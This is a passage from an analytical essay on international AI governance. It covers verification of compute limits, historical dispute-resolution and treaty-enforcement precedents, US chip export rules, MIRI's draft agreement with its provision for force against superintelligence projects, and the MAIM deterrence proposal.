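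Sacks is currently right about a training ceiling checked mainly by machines. Baker and colleagues say that violators could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they surveyed would take years to develop. Both reports predate the 2026 tests, but a detector that works on one chip in a laboratory does not change the assessment much.

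*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin School report by Ben Harack and colleagues, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with enough access could replace much of the missing technology even sooner. Both conclusions assume that governments will pay for the equipment and admit the inspectors, and a government that refuses to do either can make Sacks's prediction come true.

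His claim about "any" commitment is too broad, because some are much easier to check than others:

| Commitment | What a verifier could do | Whose argument fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Declare large data centres, or keep certain chips turned off | Count the chips, install cameras and check the power supply now, given access | The researchers' |
| Keep training in declared data centres below a high ceiling | Combine inspectors with taps, sensors and repeated computations, probably after a few years of development | Sacks's now; perhaps the researchers' later |
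| Keep every training run in the country below a low ceiling | Search for clusters too small for satellites to identify | Sacks's |
| Stop research on better algorithms | Rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Largely Sacks's |

The Cold War comparison also gives some support to starting with what is easiest to verify. Limits on missile silos, which were checked by satellite, came 15 years before the INF Treaty's inspections.

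Some Chinese commentators are just as suspicious of Washington. According to the Associated Press, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote before the September summit that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies.

Technical proof is attractive here because it requires less trust. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, argues that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing a model or its data. An American article in Lawfare makes nearly the same case for a treaty between the two countries. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, some recent Nvidia chips can already do this on a limited scale for less sensitive work, but the most sensitive computations would need heavy investment in secure data centres.

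Chinese and Western researchers wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. It discusses three complementary approaches the two governments might take: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, oversight includes inspections and audits, proof includes hashes and repeated computations, and infrastructure includes chip features and network taps. Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing, so their paper does not contradict Sacks about what is possible today.

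Oversight needs the least new technology of any approach, but neither China nor the United States has much oversight in place. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but no independent evaluator has a right to ongoing access while a company develops a model, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. In the United States, no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The main federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million. Lee and Hedlin conclude that companies in neither country supply the information that even the planned incident channel would need.

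The two governments could work on verification before agreeing on any limit. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that they use their AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers verification a suitable subject for joint research between rivals. Joint research would let engineers from both countries examine a network tap or a meter from the first drawings onwards, so they would have less reason to fear that the other side had hidden something in it than if the countries exchanged finished devices.

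## Compulsory dispute resolution and the states that reject it

Suppose inspectors calculate that a data centre performed 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP more than its owner declared, three times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. The owner's government replies that a meter was faulty and that the chips were being used to answer customers' questions. Each government will decide for itself who is right unless the agreement gives somebody the power to settle the dispute.

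Procedures for handling such disputes differ in who can start them and in whether the result binds.

| Procedure | What happens | Who can start it | Is the result binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The governments discuss the problem, sometimes in a standing commission | Usually either side | No |
| Fact-finding | Outsiders establish what happened | Usually both sides together; under some treaties, one side alone | No |
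| Arbitration | Arbitrators appointed for the case decide it | Both sides together, unless they consented in advance | Yes |
| Court | Permanent judges decide the case | Both sides together, unless they consented in advance | Yes |

Compulsory procedures depend on that advance consent, which many governments withhold because they cannot know who will sue them or over what.

### The Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907

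In 1899, 26 governments met in The Hague at the invitation of Tsar Nicholas II of Russia. Baker (2009) recounts in *Hague Peace Conferences (1899 and 1907)* that they could not agree to limit armaments, but they made more progress on settling disputes. Russia proposed "obligatory" (compulsory) arbitration for certain disputes that touched neither a state's vital interests nor its honour.

Germany refused to accept the Russian articles on obligatory arbitration. Its delegate, Philipp Zorn, said governments had too little experience of arbitration to bind themselves in advance, according to William Hull's history *The Two Hague Conferences* (1908). Britain, the United States, Italy and Austria did not want to override him, because the committee had so far acted unanimously. The committee dropped the articles, and the final convention merely noted that states could agree to obligatory arbitration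 later.

In return, Germany accepted the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which still exists. Despite its name, it is a list of available arbitrators with an office to support them, and it cannot summon a state.

The 1899 convention also provided for commissions of inquiry to establish disputed facts, but again only where neither honour nor vital interests were at stake. Britain and Russia soon went further, after Russian warships fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea in 1904, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. They sent the dispute to a commission of admirals, who found that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid compensation. But when delegates revised the rules in 1907, they kept inquiries voluntary and barred commissions from deciding who was responsible (Hill, d'Estournelles de Constant and Scott, 1908, *The Second Hague Peace Conference*).

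By that second conference, Germany had signed arbitration treaties with Britain and the United States, so it could no longer claim inexperience. Its chief delegate, Baron Marschall von Bieberstein, now supported obligatory arbitration between pairs of states but opposed a worldwide treaty. He argued that two countries can foresee most of their possible disputes, whereas a worldwide treaty would expose each state to unpredictable claims from every other. His colleague Johannes Kriege added that the proposed exceptions for honour, independence and vital interests would make arbitration obligatory in name only.

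Supporters replied that treaties between two states contained the same exceptions. They also proposed a list of subjects on which states would arbitrate without exceptions. A committee voted on 24 subjects, including weights and measures, the estates of dead sailors and free care for poor foreigners who were sick. Only eight won a majority, and Germany and Austria voted against all 24.

Kriege had a point about the exceptions, since a government that decides for itself what counts as a vital interest can avoid arbitrating any case. But Germany also rejected compulsory arbitration of minor subjects without any exceptions, so better drafting probably would not have changed its position. Joseph Choate, the chief American delegate, said Marschall treated arbitration as "an image which he adores in the sky".

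The full draft failed despite winning 32 votes to nine, with three abstentions, because the conference required near-unanimity. According to Hill and colleagues, some of the nine probably voted against it mainly to avoid isolating the others. The conference instead declared that it unanimously accepted the principle of obligatory arbitration. The American delegation abstained because it considered the declaration a retreat from what 32 states had been ready to sign.

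States did adopt one narrower obligation. Creditor states agreed not to use force to collect contract debts from another government unless the debtor refused arbitration or ignored the award.

D'Estournelles de Constant, a French delegate, observed that the 32 states in the majority had a finished treaty and needed only to sign it. They never signed it, although a treaty among themselves would have taken nothing from Germany.

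### Compulsory jurisdiction among the willing

After the First World War, a committee of jurists wanted any member of the League of Nations to be able to sue any other in the new Permanent Court of International Justice, but the larger powers objected. In 1920 the League adopted a compromise, the *optional clause*, which let a state accept the court's jurisdiction in advance for disputes with other states that did the same. Germany accepted it in 1927.

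The clause is now Article 36(2) of the statute of the International Court of Justice, which replaced the older court in 1946. A state's declaration applies only "in relation to any other State accepting the same obligation" (International Court of Justice, *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory*, 2022). A state that stays out therefore cannot use the clause to sue those that join.

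About 75 of the 193 members of the United Nations now accept the clause. Since both sides must have accepted it, the clause covers at most 2,775 of the 18,528 possible pairs of members, or 15%. (The Court can also hear a case if both states consent to it, or under a clause in a particular treaty.)

Exclusions reduce the coverage further. Bulgaria excluded disputes over the law of the sea in 2015, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Statuut van het Internationaal Gerechtshof*. Canada's declaration in the same database excludes some disputes over fisheries enforcement and allows Canada to add exclusions at any time with immediate effect. Iran accepted the clause in June 2023, but only for disputes about the legal immunity of states and their property, and sued Canada on that subject the next day.

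When a state excludes some disputes from the Court's jurisdiction, any state it sues can also rely on that exclusion. France had excluded any matter it considered domestic. When it sued Norway over unpaid loans, Norway relied on the French exclusion, and the Court dismissed the case in 1957.

Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain still accepts the optional clause on the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The Soviet Union never did, and neither has Russia. China withdrew its predecessor government's acceptance in 1972. France withdrew in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific, and the United States announced its withdrawal in 1985, after Nicaragua had sued it for supporting armed rebels.

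Britain continued to accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction but narrowed its acceptance. The Marshall Islands sued it in 2014 for failing to pursue nuclear disarmament, and the Court dismissed the case in 2016. A few months later, Britain excluded disputes over nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the NPT also consented and took part. A major power might similarly accept a court's jurisdiction in general but exclude disputes over AI.

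### A binding award against an absent state

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea makes binding procedures the default for settling disputes. Each party can choose the International Court of Justice, a special tribunal in Hamburg, ordinary arbitration, or arbitration by experts in subjects such as fisheries. If two parties have not chosen the same forum, their dispute goes to ordinary arbitration.

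Under Article 298, a party can exclude disputes about sea boundaries and historic title, military activities, some law enforcement, and matters before the Security Council. China excluded all of these in 2006.

The convention still requires some states that exclude boundary disputes to accept conciliation, in which a commission recommends a settlement but cannot impose one. Timor-Leste started this procedure against Australia in 2016. Australia argued that the commission had no authority to hear the case but kept taking part after losing that argument. The two countries signed a boundary treaty in 2018.

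In January 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration against China over the South China Sea. China refused to take part, arguing that the real issues were who owned the islands and where the sea boundaries lay. The convention does not cover ownership of islands, and China had opted out of arbitration over sea boundaries. The case went ahead without China. The president of the Hamburg tribunal appointed the arbitrators that China would have helped to choose, and the arbitrators treated a Chinese position paper as an objection to their jurisdiction.

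In July 2016, the arbitrators found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources in most of the area inside the "nine-dash line" it draws around the South China Sea. They also found that China had unlawfully interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration. Their award avoided ruling on who owned any island or where a boundary ran.

The exclusions had some effect. The arbitrators declined to rule on a standoff between Chinese ships and Philippine marines at Second Thomas Shoal because it was a military activity. They did rule on China's construction of artificial islands, partly because China had described the work as civilian.

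China called the award "null and void" and kept the islands. It let Filipino fishermen back to Scarborough Shoal in late 2016, after a new Philippine president sought better relations, but later blocked them again. The award gave the Philippines a legal position that Australia, Japan and the United States have since endorsed, but it did not make Chinese coastguard ships leave.

A ruling can still have some effect when a state refuses to appear. Russia boycotted a case that the Netherlands brought after Russian officers seized the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* in 2013, but it paid €2.7 million in a 2019 settlement, about half of what the arbitrators had awarded. Russia gave up far less by paying than China would have by abandoning its claims in the South China Sea. A ruling ordering a major power to give up a lead in AI would be closer to the Chinese case.

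### The Appellate Body and its substitute

In the World Trade Organization (WTO), a member can bring a complaint without the other side's consent, and a panel rules on it. Until 2019 the loser could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven members and needed three to hear a case. Rulings became binding unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject them, so in practice the loser could not block them.

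Appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, however, needed consensus. American officials complained that its members invented obligations governments had never accepted, treated their own past rulings as precedents and missed deadlines. The United States blocked a reappointment in 2016 and every appointment from 2017. By 11 December 2019 only one member remained, too few to hear a new appeal.

Because one government has refused to fill vacancies on the appeals body, nobody can decide appeals. Any member that loses a case can therefore file an appeal and keep the panel's ruling from becoming binding. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after losing a case the European Union had brought against its ban on exporting nickel ore.

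Other members then created a substitute for use among themselves. Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules allows two members to agree to arbitrate. In 2020, a group of 16 members, counting the European Union as one, promised in advance to use this procedure for appeals, according to *Multiparty Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*, from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Like the optional clause, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) binds only those who join, and only towards one another.

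Thirty-four participants signed a ministerial statement in March 2026, according to the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026). Counting the EU's 27 countries separately brings the total to 61 of the WTO's 166 members. China, Japan, Brazil and Britain are among the participants, but the United States, India, Indonesia and South Korea are not.

When the MPIA had 58 members, they accounted for 59.5% of world trade, according to Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025). The MPIA can reach a smaller share of disputes, because both parties must be members.

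Governments have rarely used the MPIA. Its arbitrators issued their first award in December 2022, largely upholding an EU complaint about Colombian duties on frozen fries. In July 2025 they ruled largely for the EU in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad. China argued its side in this case, although it had boycotted the South China Sea arbitration. Members may settle earlier when they know that the loser cannot escape a ruling, so the low number of appeals does not prove that the MPIA has failed.

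Pelc, in *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?*, finds that governments joined the MPIA mainly to be able to bring challenges of their own. Britain said in 2025 that it was joining because it saw "no immediate prospect" of ending the deadlock, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025). Sumana and Van den Bossche, in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* (2025), expect the Appellate Body to stay out of action for years and hope the MPIA will eventually serve every WTO member.

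The substitute works because two members can settle a trade dispute without American help, but it cannot settle a dispute with the United States. For an AI agreement, this limit matters most if Washington or Beijing is the likely defendant.

### Why arms-control treaties use commissions

The American and Soviet governments never gave a court power over their nuclear treaties. In 1972 they created the Standing Consultative Commission, in which officials from both sides met privately to discuss compliance. Later treaties had similar bodies, including the Bilateral Consultative Commission under New START.

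In these commissions, an American official could raise a suspicion without publishing the satellite photograph behind it, and a Soviet official could correct a problem without admitting guilt. The two sides could also agree on what an unclear clause meant, whereas a judge might have picked an interpretation that neither could accept.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union complained about shelters that the United States had put over missile silos, because they hid the silos from satellites. After discussions in the commission, the Americans changed the shelters and eventually removed them. The United States questioned some new Soviet silos and later accepted that they were for launch control and did not hold missiles.

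The ABM Treaty's commission had no way to end a dispute if one side held firm. The United States raised the Krasnoyarsk radar with the commission in 1983, and the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989, after its politics had changed. The INF Treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 about the Russian cruise missile but did not resolve the dispute. In November 2022 Russia postponed a meeting of the New START commission just before it was due to start, and the commission never met again.

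A court would have faced the same difficulty in these cases, because neither government would have let foreign judges decide a question it considered vital to its survival. The Hague delegates made an exception for such questions.

Multilateral treaties have gone only slightly further toward compulsory dispute resolution. A state's safeguards agreement with the IAEA normally allows either side to demand binding arbitration, except over whether the Board of Governors was right to find the state in breach, which is the most important kind of dispute. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only by mutual consent.

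### A disputed finding under two AI texts

Article XI of MIRI's draft starts with consultation. Suppose the data centre with the undeclared 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is in Brazil, which has joined the agreement. Any party can notify Brazil of its concern. Brazil must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the maximum the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues say that even five days may be too long.

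If Brazil's explanation does not satisfy the complaining party, that party can ask the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, to help decide the matter. If both members conclude that Brazil broke the agreement, they can order extra monitoring or make Brazil surrender chips. The procedure is compulsory for Brazil, and Article XI offers no appeal to a court.

If the data centre were in China and the United States made the complaint, China could block a finding against itself, because the Council acts by consensus and neither Article III, which sets its voting rules, nor Article XI requires an accused member to step aside. The United States could do the same if the roles were reversed. Article XI therefore provides only consultation for disputes between these two states, which are the disputes that would matter most.

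More evidence might not break the deadlock, because China could also refuse a further inspection. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council objects. In their version, however, every Council member must consent to an inspection, and the inspected state must also approve the inspectors.

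The draft also has the Appellate Body's weakness. The Council appoints the head of the agreement's technical body to a four-year term, so either Council member could leave the post empty by refusing every candidate.

Scher and colleagues want governments to wait for the Council's decision before acting alone against a suspected violator. If the Council reached no decision, the complaining government would have less reason to wait. They accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Giving each of the two powers a veto may be necessary to get them to join.

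The Council of Europe's AI convention has a weaker clause. Under Article 29, parties to a dispute must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice, including through the conference of the parties. The conference can encourage a friendly settlement but cannot impose one.

The convention's exemptions would probably exclude the data-centre case. A better test is a welfare system that uses AI to detect fraud. Suppose a national regulator finds on inspection that the system discriminates against immigrants, but the government rejects the finding. Another party could call this a breach of the convention and ask for talks, but Article 29 gives nobody the power to make a binding decision. In most European countries, a person harmed by the system could eventually take the government to the European Court of Human Rights for violating a different treaty, but that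 court has no jurisdiction over the United States or Canada.

Drafters of a stronger AI agreement could adapt the WTO's voting rule. A panel of technical experts would decide only how much computation took place, and its finding would stand unless every Council member voted to reject it. The accused state could no longer block the finding alone, although each government would still decide how to respond. To stop a member from emptying the panel by blocking appointments, experts could stay in office until they were replaced.

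The United States and China both accepted a voting rule like this for trade, but neither has accepted binding rulings on its own compliance with an arms-control treaty. They might accept a panel limited to measurements more readily than a court, as Britain and Russia accepted an inquiry in 1904. But Britain and Russia agreed to that inquiry after the incident, when both already wanted to avoid a war.

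## Enforcement against violators and pressure on non-parties

A binding ruling can establish that a state exceeded a limit, but other governments still have to decide how to respond. Their legal position depends on whether that state joined the agreement, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without its consent. If Brazil joined an AI agreement and then trained a model above the agreed limit, the other parties could hold it responsible for a breach, but they could not if it had never joined.

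Governments can pressure a non-party by withholding things they never owed it, such as aid. They need a stronger justification for measures that break their own commitments, such as a tariff above the limit they agreed to in the WTO. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization.

The Security Council can get around Article 34 by imposing a treaty's terms on a state that never accepted them. The Charter obliges United Nations members to carry out the Council's decisions, and almost every state is a member. Such a decision needs the support of nine of the Council's 15 members and no veto from any of the five permanent members.

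### From a finding to a penalty

The mildest penalty for a party is the loss of rights inside the organisation, such as its vote. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention also allows other parties to suspend their own obligations after a *material breach*, such as the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. After Russia stopped sharing data under New START in 2023, the United States withheld its own data and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

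Suspension is harder to use in a treaty with many parties because it can harm those that have complied. If Brazil trained an oversized model in breach of the treaty and Japan responded by training its own, South Korea would face two such models instead of one. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets any party suspend its obligations to all the others on its own only when a breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret nuclear arsenal might.

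Parties can also help a violator comply. In 1995 Russia told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it would miss the deadline for ending production of ozone-depleting chemicals. They restricted its exports of those chemicals, and foreign donors paid to close the factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000. This approach suits a government that lacks the money to comply, but it would not have worked on North Korea or Syria, whose governments wanted the weapons they had promised not to have.

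### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1993, three weeks before the IAEA's Board found it in breach, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two new reactors.

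That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal again, and the next month the IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only expressed concern.

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Council passed Resolution 1718 five days later, three years and eight months after the referral. The resolution banned trade with North Korea in major weapons and luxury goods. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but concede that the penalties did not stop the programme. North Korea had tested five more weapons by the end of 2017.

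Earlier sanctions might have worked better, though North Korea already traded little with most of the world. China, its main trading partner, feared that the North Korean government might collapse and enforced the sanctions unevenly. In 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that reported on violations.

### Syria keeps its chemical weapons

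Syria was a non-party to the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013. That August, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia then brokered a deal under which Syria joined the convention and gave up its declared stocks. By June 2014, ships had taken about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals out of the country.

When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Security Council promised to impose measures if Syria failed to comply. Syrian forces later used chlorine as a weapon, and in April 2017 they used sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun. UN and OPCW investigators held the government responsible. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions over earlier attacks, and that autumn Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

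The OPCW's members could act without the UN Security Council, but their powers were weaker. In April 2021, four years after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, they voted 87 to 15 to take away Syria's vote and its right to hold office in the organisation.

The United States had fired missiles at a Syrian airbase within days of that attack, and it struck again with Britain and France in 2018, both times without the Council's authorization. Reports of chemical attacks became rare after 2018. The strikes may have contributed, but the government was also winning the war and had less use for the weapons. Inspectors gained real access only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

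Both governments had a permanent member of the Security Council to protect them. Under an AI agreement, the violator might itself be a permanent member, such as the United States or China, and could veto sanctions against itself. The other parties would then have to organise any penalty outside the Council.

### Trade bans and payments in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 included trade restrictions that put pressure on non-parties. From 1990, parties could not import chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Parties also agreed to stop importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other products that contained CFCs. They considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but concluded that customs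 officers could not identify such goods.

A non-party could avoid the bans without joining if it showed that it obeyed the limits. This rule mattered to Taiwan, which could not become a party because the United Nations does not recognise it as a state.

China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Both expected to make many more refrigerators, and they wanted richer countries to pay for the switch to other chemicals. In London in 1990, the parties created a fund to cover the extra costs of developing countries. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol also gave developing countries a ten-year grace period.

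The size and timing of the offer suggest that money mattered most for these two countries. They had large home markets, so losing exports would have hurt them less than smaller manufacturers. South Korea is the best evidence that the trade bans worked. According to the trade researcher Duncan Brack, it had begun to expand CFC production but joined in 1992 after concluding that exclusion from Western markets would cost too much.

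Scott Barrett, whose treaty model appears earlier, later argued that the bans gave countries more reason to join as membership grew, since each new member closed another market to those outside. But the bans, the fund and cheaper substitutes for CFCs all arrived within a few years of each other, so nobody can measure their separate effects precisely. Parties also never had to enforce the bans for long against a large economy, because all the large economies joined.

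### Nordhaus's climate club

In 2015 William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, proposed using trade penalties to hold together an expensive climate agreement. Members of his *climate club* would each charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions. To make staying outside expensive, they would also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was released in producing them.

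Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, each of which joins only if membership leaves it better off. Without a tariff, no club with a meaningful carbon price survived. At $25 a tonne of carbon dioxide, a tariff of about 2% brought in nearly every region. A carbon price of $50 needed a tariff of around 5%, and at $100 even a 10% tariff failed to sustain a large club. Penalties therefore have to grow as an agreement demands more of its members, and at some point they stop being enough.

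In the ten-state example above, an outsider is always 7 better off than if it joined, so any fixed penalty above 7 would bring it in. Somebody has to impose the penalty, however, and in Nordhaus's model a small tariff benefits the members because it pushes down the prices that foreign sellers charge. His figures assume that the penalised states do not retaliate, and he wanted governments to change trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation.

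Governments have not tried William Nordhaus's design for a climate club. The Climate Club that the G7 launched in 2022 lacks the penalty tariff on non-members that gives countries a reason to join in his model.

Tariffs would be a weak response to a competitor in AI. If a state sold $500 billion of goods a year to the members, a 5% tariff would collect at most $25 billion, and a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power might be willing to pay that. Tariffs could be more effective against a state that would lose little by accepting the rules. Proposals for middle powers to attach safety conditions to market access rely on the same idea.

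### American controls on AI chips

Restricting advanced chips gives governments more leverage than restricting general trade, because frontier developers cannot do without the chips and few companies can make them. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries' data centres, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap.

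The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives certain customers a large amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these customers are companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. These 22 places include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

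The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. At half their rated speed, 750 H100s would take about a month to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so a Chinese company could complete a run at MIRI's ceiling without its supplier needing a licence under this rule.

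The rule also applies to chips that buyers have already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre in Malaysia needs American permission if it starts renting its chips to Chinese companies above the threshold. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence.

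About 40 countries already faced licence requirements for advanced chips, and the rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). American-owned buyers there are exempt if exporters report the shipments. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, The Vanguard USA reports. These five countries therefore face pressure even though neither they nor the United States has joined any agreement to limit AI.

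BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep existing restrictions from being circumvented. Morrison Foerster describes it as part of a longer effort to deny Chinese companies the computing power for frontier models, within the economic and military struggle between the United States and China. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. On the day the rule took effect, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should coordinate more closely on AI safety risks.

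The American controls currently serve the country's rivalry with China. The Montreal Protocol's bans ended for any state that accepted its limits, whereas no safety commitment by China would lift the American restrictions. The rule also leaves American companies free to train models of any size. China could reasonably conclude that the United States cares more about leading in AI than about limiting it.

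The United States could still offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, and the ownership records would help inspectors find out who uses the chips. But American officials may be unwilling to trade away an advantage they consider vital. The offer will also lose value as China makes more of its own chips, and the controls give it a strong reason to do so.

### How MIRI's draft treats outsiders

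Article I of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let only parties have AI chips and the factories that make them, and inspectors could monitor how parties use them. Parties could not sell AI chips to non-parties, and would need the technical body's permission to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops.

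Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, but the draft's commentary suggests that members could cut off this access too if necessary. The commentary also proposes a special arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan could declare itself bound by the AI limits without joining the agreement, just as it accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the NPT.

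| | Montreal Protocol | US chip rule of November 2026 | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces restrictions | Non-parties | Chinese and other listed customers anywhere; buyers in about 45 countries | Non-parties |
| How to escape them | Join, or obey the limits | Obtain a licence | Join, or accept an equivalent arrangement |
| Do the states imposing them limit themselves? | Yes | No | Yes |

If a state pursued superintelligence despite the embargo, members would normally try economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If those failed, Article XII would allow "Protective Actions" against both parties and non-parties. Members could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its data centres by military force.

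Article XII requires credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. But elsewhere the draft presumes this aim whenever someone exceeds the training limits without permission. A non-party that trained a weather model with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could therefore be suspected of trying to build superintelligence because it exceeded a limit it had never accepted.

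The article also requires the attacker's action to be necessary and proportionate, to minimise harm to civilians where practical, and to stop once the danger has passed. The attacker may not annex territory or overthrow a government, and it must publish its purpose, the facilities it is targeting and the conditions for ending the operation. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews the action and can penalise an unjustified one, unless the attacker is the United States or China and uses its veto.

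### Objections to Article XII

Members of the agreement can promise not to treat one another's attacks as aggression, but Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties prevents them from making that promise for an outsider. They also cannot contract out of the UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would extend it to an imminent attack, but a training run falls well short of that.

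The draft's commentary replies that superintelligence could threaten everyone so quickly that governments would have to act first. It cites as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear plants in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These precedents show that states sometimes use force against weapons programmes, but not that the law allows it. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

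A reader who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone may find the legal objection irrelevant, but to a government that doubts this, Article XII looks like permission for a small group of states to start preventive wars. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to accept limited military action once they understand the danger, so their legal argument depends on first convincing governments of the risk.

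An attack could also start a larger war, especially if the target had nuclear weapons. The paper argues that force is a last resort and that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one. Writing the threat down also makes it possible to set limits on the use of force.

The assurance that force would come last is weaker because sanctions take months to hurt, while a large cluster could reach the ceiling within days. The draft lets members skip milder steps in "time-sensitive situations", which would include most training runs at large data centres. Members could gain time by acting when a state gathers the chips, since an unmonitored cluster also violates the draft, but they would then be considering force against a data centre that had not yet been used to train anything.

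Outsiders could also object that the United States and China would write the rules, hold the vetoes and decide who gets chips. The authors reply that power over the agreement should reflect the two countries' power over AI, and that any state can gain access to chips by joining. The draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to the rest, whereas the draft would hold the United States and China to the same ceiling as everyone else, though only they could change it.

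The enforcement scheme assumes that both the United States and China join. Together they could probably cut off a smaller state's chip supply and deter it from building a large data centre. But China has its own chip factories and a veto in the UN Security Council. If it were the holdout, the remaining members would have to choose between tolerating its training runs and attacking a nuclear power.

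### Deterrence without a treaty

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. He wrote the proposal with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

One argument for deterrence starts with a government that sees a rival about to build superintelligence. The rival could dominate every other state if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. In either case, the government has reason to sabotage the project, first by secretly corrupting training runs and, if that failed, by damaging data centres. A state that expects this response has less reason to race.

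Deterrence doesn't require any state's consent, so the threat applies to holdouts as much as to parties. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence can also slow both sides, whereas a race speeds both up. They consider it promising but think it would probably delay the most advanced systems without stopping progress permanently.

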